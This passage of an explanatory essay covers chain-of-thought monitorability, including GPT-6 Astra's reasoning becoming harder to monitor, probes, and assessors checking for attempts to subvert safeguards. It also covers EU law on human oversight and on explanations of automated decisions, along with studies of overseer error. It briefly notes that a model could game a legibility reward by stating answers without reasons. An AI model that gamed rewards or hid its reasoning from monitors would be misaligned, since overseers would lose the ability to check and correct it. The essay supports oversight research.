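information gained = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading

If a reader thinks two outputs are equally likely, her uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes her 90 per cent sure of one of them, her uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so she has gained about 0.53 bits of information. The method needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had compressed it.

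A model could in principle earn this reward by stating its answer early without giving reasons. Bakker and Anwar found that the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence that the model did more than that. But a developer would still need to check whether people learned why the model chose its answer.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) called this limitation reassuring for safety. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from adversarial tests, and Astra kept to safety and security restrictions better than Sol overall. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and needed ways to audit models without relying on their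 written reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues later examined possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that stronger base models, and models with certain design changes, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Some kinds of training can also give models more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, and Inc. Russia notes that models with more control were no better at avoiding monitoring in some tests. Even so, the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models get smarter.

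Part of Astra's network feeds its output back into itself before the model writes anything, so some reasoning can continue without passing through text. This design change bears directly on the argument by Korbak and colleagues. Kahn reports that critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

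### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, as they did with AlphaZero and the diamond programs. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might reveal a reason that the text leaves out. Bakker and Anwar tested probes, the simple classifiers that Roger and colleagues had used to look for fake diamonds. After the extra training, probes became better at predicting when a model would give an unsafe response.

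An overseer could use such a warning to stop a model, but it wouldn't explain much. A probe looks for something a researcher has already chosen, and its output is usually a score. If a probe flagged the flood plan as unsafe, the council wouldn't know whether to examine the meadow, the motors or the closing rule. Schut and colleagues got usable ideas out of AlphaZero, but only after a lot of filtering and with chess champions to help interpret them. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought reliable, practical tools of this kind would require further breakthroughs.

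### Who pays for readable reasoning?

According to Kahn, studies have found that designs like Astra's can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If so, a company that insists on the ordinary design because it is more readable would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same work. Inc. Russia describes a similar trade-off in earlier OpenAI research. A smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power.

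The developer and its customers would bear this burden, but many of the people protected by readable reasoning are neither. A customer comparing two services can see the price and the quality of the answers, but will rarely need to read the reasoning until something goes wrong. Winter (2026) says in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability can't come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise AI. Competition will push companies to make that trade anyway unless their rivals face the same limit.

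Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research, and says it uses significant computing power to monitor Astra's use of tools. These are useful steps, but we can't tell from a stated goal how much performance the company would give up to preserve monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical requirements. Such a standard would address the competitive problem better than separate promises.

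Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company keeps its promises. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Another, Goodfire, will study the models' internal activity. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

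A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who had raised concerns about legibility. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published in Understanding AI, reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute the company's account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

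Some customers could afford to pay more for readable reasoning. Doubling the computing bill would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but a city that needs one flood plan could easily pay $50,000 for computing instead of $5,000 when the barrier will cost hundreds of millions. However, the city can choose a readable model only if some developer still makes one.

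## European law: duties to oversee and explain automated decisions

If competition gives developers little reason to keep AI systems understandable, a legislature can require them to. The European Union has tried this in two laws. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that machines make about them using their personal data.

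### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly addressed to the company that supplies a high-risk system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it has to enable the overseers to do five things:

1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong.
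2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly, with the help of any interpretation tools available.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Suppose a bank employee oversees a system that scores loan applicants. She would have to know, for instance, that the supplier had tested it mostly on people with regular salaries, and she would have to read a score of 0.7 as an estimated chance of repayment, not a mark out of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, she could override the system "in any particular situation", so she could lend to an applicant it had rejected. But no clause requires her to know whether the bank's lending policy makes sense, or what would happen to the town if every bank used the same system.

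The clause on automation bias is weak even for single decisions. Overseers must be able to remain *aware* of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which a warning on the screen might achieve, but they don't have to resist it. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

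### When the duties begin

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it. The law's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 14 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
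| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also rewrote the Act's general duty to train staff, so organisations no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

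Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that the organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

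It is uncertain when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus neither amended the article nor postponed its chapter, so the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. A company could argue that nobody can use the right before then, and a court may have to decide.

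### A refused phone contract

The GDPR's right to an explanation is older, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what that right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. A credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

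The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but this suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her enough information to understand the assessment. The ruling was final, yet the agency sent nothing more, and the city authorities responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already done enough.

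CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the judges said she should receive the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The judges asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

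The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain.

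The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency requires 60 points and an applicant gets 20 for her age, 15 for her neighbourhood and 17 for the year she has spent at her address, for a total of 52. Real formulas may have hundreds of terms, and reading one would help her very little. Learning that she would have passed after three years at the same address would be more useful. She might then reply that she has lived there for five and that the agency's records are wrong.

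This is close to the test of understanding for the flood plan. But a short explanation is harder to check than a formula. With the formula and her data, CK could have hired somebody to recalculate her score, and would have found that it didn't match the one that lost her the contract. The words "actually applied" mean the agency can't invent a simpler method for her benefit, and the CJEU said the agency must explain any difference between the real profile and the one it sent her. But somebody still has to look at the system to find out whether the agency has told the truth.

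Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR by generally denying access wherever it would reveal a trade secret. This seems a fair compromise for a credit score. CK must still rely on a judge, who may in turn rely on an expert, but the last person in that chain can examine the evidence. An expert could probably recalculate a score from a formula in an afternoon, but examining the billions of numbers inside a large AI model wouldn't show her why it had refused someone credit.

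The judgment also didn't end CK's case, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to settle the dispute, as its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) press release explains. By the time of the judgment, more than five years had passed since the ruling in her favour. Few people will pursue this right over a phone contract if it takes that long.

### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

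*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can avoid a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone sign them. Officials who use their discretion often override an algorithm's good advice and follow its bad advice. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but they then rely on the same staff to catch its errors.

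In London police trials of facial recognition, for example, which Green cites, Fussey and Murray found that officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible, but only eight were verifiably correct. The two-person rule might have helped if the second officer had really checked separately. Policing is one of the areas where EU lawmakers can waive that rule.

In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They could not easily tell the two apart, because discrimination may show up only across many decisions. An overseer who sees one application at a time can find each recommendation reasonable.

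Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors diagnose six cases with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors. Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But these doctors were probably better prepared than most people who will oversee AI systems under Article 14.

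Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Oversight can still be worthwhile, because a city may accept slightly worse average decisions to avoid a rare disaster. But the finding counts against trying to supervise a superior system by judging each of its outputs.

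The best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result only briefly, but it deserves a lot of weight because it comes from real decisions. The staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent reasons to doubt a score.

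Green's second criticism, which would apply even if overseers were fairly good, is that human oversight makes it easier for the people who choose to buy and use a system to avoid blame for its mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system are more responsible than the detective. Article 14 could also help a company avoid blame if it can point to an overseer who was "aware" of automation bias.

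Regulators will also struggle to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit a requirement for human oversight. An inspector can see whether there is a stop button, but she would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time. For many decisions nobody knows the right answer, so she can't prove that an overseer relied too much on the system.

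### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation might help the overseer by showing where the machine went wrong. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in the United States, who were asked to diagnose the cause of patients' severe breathing problems in written cases. Some saw predictions from an ordinary AI model and some from a deliberately biased one. The explanations were images that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

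| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations of the biased model marked areas unrelated to the illness, which should have warned the clinicians. But the clinicians did only slightly better with the explanations than without them, and the difference could be due to chance.

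In other experiments, explanations did harm. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and one in which trust rose even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York flats, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who could see how a simple model calculated its estimates were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who couldn't. They may have had too much information to notice that a particular flat was unusual.

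Explanations can help people avoid relying too much on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. When checking took nearly as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the AI's answer.

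That would account for much of the disagreement between the studies. A doctor can't tell from a heat map on an X-ray whether the diagnosis is right, but a person can see whether a marked path through a maze is blocked. The same point supports the CJEU's suggestion to tell people how a change in their data would change the result. CK knows her own address better than any credit agency does, so she could check facts like that even if she couldn't check the method.

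Requiring people to think before they see the machine's answer may work better than explaining the answer afterwards. In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that participants subject to this or similar measures relied less on wrong advice than those who simply got an explanation. Participants also liked these measures least. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend such steps for high-impact actions and recommend that officials justify decisions in their own words. They warn that organisations can keep nominal oversight while losing the ability to scrutinise recommendations. Their paper reports no new experiments, but the evidence from the software company whose reviewers fell behind fits this warning.

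### A right to an explanation of a phone contract, but not of a flood plan

Suppose the coastal city builds its barrier, the water floods a street in the town across the estuary, and a resident there asks why the plan allowed this. The GDPR gives the resident no right to an explanation. CK had that right because a machine had used her personal data to make a decision about her, whereas the flood plan uses tide tables and ground levels and makes no decision about any particular person.

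The AI Act doesn't help her much either. Annex III has entries for exams, hiring, credit, benefits, policing and courts, but none for drafting a budget, a transport policy or a flood plan. It does list AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Article 14 will apply to those systems, but Article 86 excludes them, even though a mistake in one could affect a whole city at once.

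Even if lawmakers added policy drafting to the list of high-risk uses, Article 14 would require overseers to understand the drafting system and interpret its output, but not to know what the plan would do to the city. Giving every resident a right to an individual explanation would not fix this, because residents might each learn how the plan affects their own house without anyone having asked whether the city should have built something else.

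### Rules that already apply to plans

Article 27 of the AI Act comes a little closer because it covers groups as well as individuals. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The assessment covers the system but not the policies these bodies make with it, and critical infrastructure is exempt here too. The Omnibus requires a standard questionnaire for these assessments, possibly filled in with an automated tool. This will save small councils time, but it could also let officials complete the assessment without much thought.

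The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, to give it access to their systems and explain them. The office does not have to wait for an individual to complain. But it can use this power only to enforce the Act, which contains no duty to explain a flood plan.

The EU's Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive of 2001, an older law, gives the town across the estuary more protection. It covers many public plans for water, transport, energy and land use. The authority must report on a plan's likely significant effects, including those on people and property, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. It must also consult the public, publish its reasons for choosing the plan, and monitor the results so that it can respond to unforeseen harm. A council that left the town out of this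 process would probably be breaking the law, whether an engineer or an AI system had drawn up the plan.

An official relying on an AI-drafted plan would therefore have to explain why it was better than the alternatives, and "the system recommended it" would be a poor explanation. But the directive doesn't stop her from having the same system write the environmental report, choose the alternatives and answer the public's objections. The system might choose weak alternatives that make its own plan look good. Every document could then be in order even if nobody at the council could defend the plan.

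Duties to give reasons have a similar limit. The EU treaties require the EU's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, so that people can understand them and courts can review them. But for measures that apply to everyone, the CJEU has long accepted a statement of the general situation and aims. A decision about one company may therefore need more detailed reasons than a regulation that affects millions of people. This is sensible, since legislators can't justify every technical choice, but it gives courts little occasion to ask whether anyone understood an AI-drafted regulation.

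Limits on delegation don't address the problem either. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the CJEU has restricted the transfer of wide discretionary powers to outside bodies, and the treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. But if an AI system writes a policy and the council votes for it, the council has formally kept its power.

The CJEU has already looked past this kind of formality in a credit case. A German agency, SCHUFA, produced scores, and lenders made the final decisions. According to Out-Law, the court treated the score itself as the decision because it played a "determining role" in the outcome. A legislature could apply the same test to policy by asking whether a council ever changes its AI system's drafts. The answer would need careful interpretation, since a council might accept 50 drafts unchanged because they were good. The council could also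 start making pointless changes to look independent, as Green warns about quotas for overriding algorithms.

Green proposes examining the arrangement before anyone uses it. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all, and provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. For the flood plan, the council might have to publish how many planted faults its engineers had found in earlier AI-drafted designs. This would be expensive for a small town, though several towns could share the trials.

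Lawmakers could add a duty that applies to the plan itself. They could require the published reasons to be the ones "actually applied", in the CJEU's phrase, so that a council couldn't adopt a persuasive justification unrelated to the design. They could also require the responsible official to answer questions at a public hearing without her AI assistant. For example, an engineer from the town across the estuary might ask what would happen if the river and the tide peaked on the same night. If the official couldn't answer, the council would have to postpone the vote until someone on its staff could.
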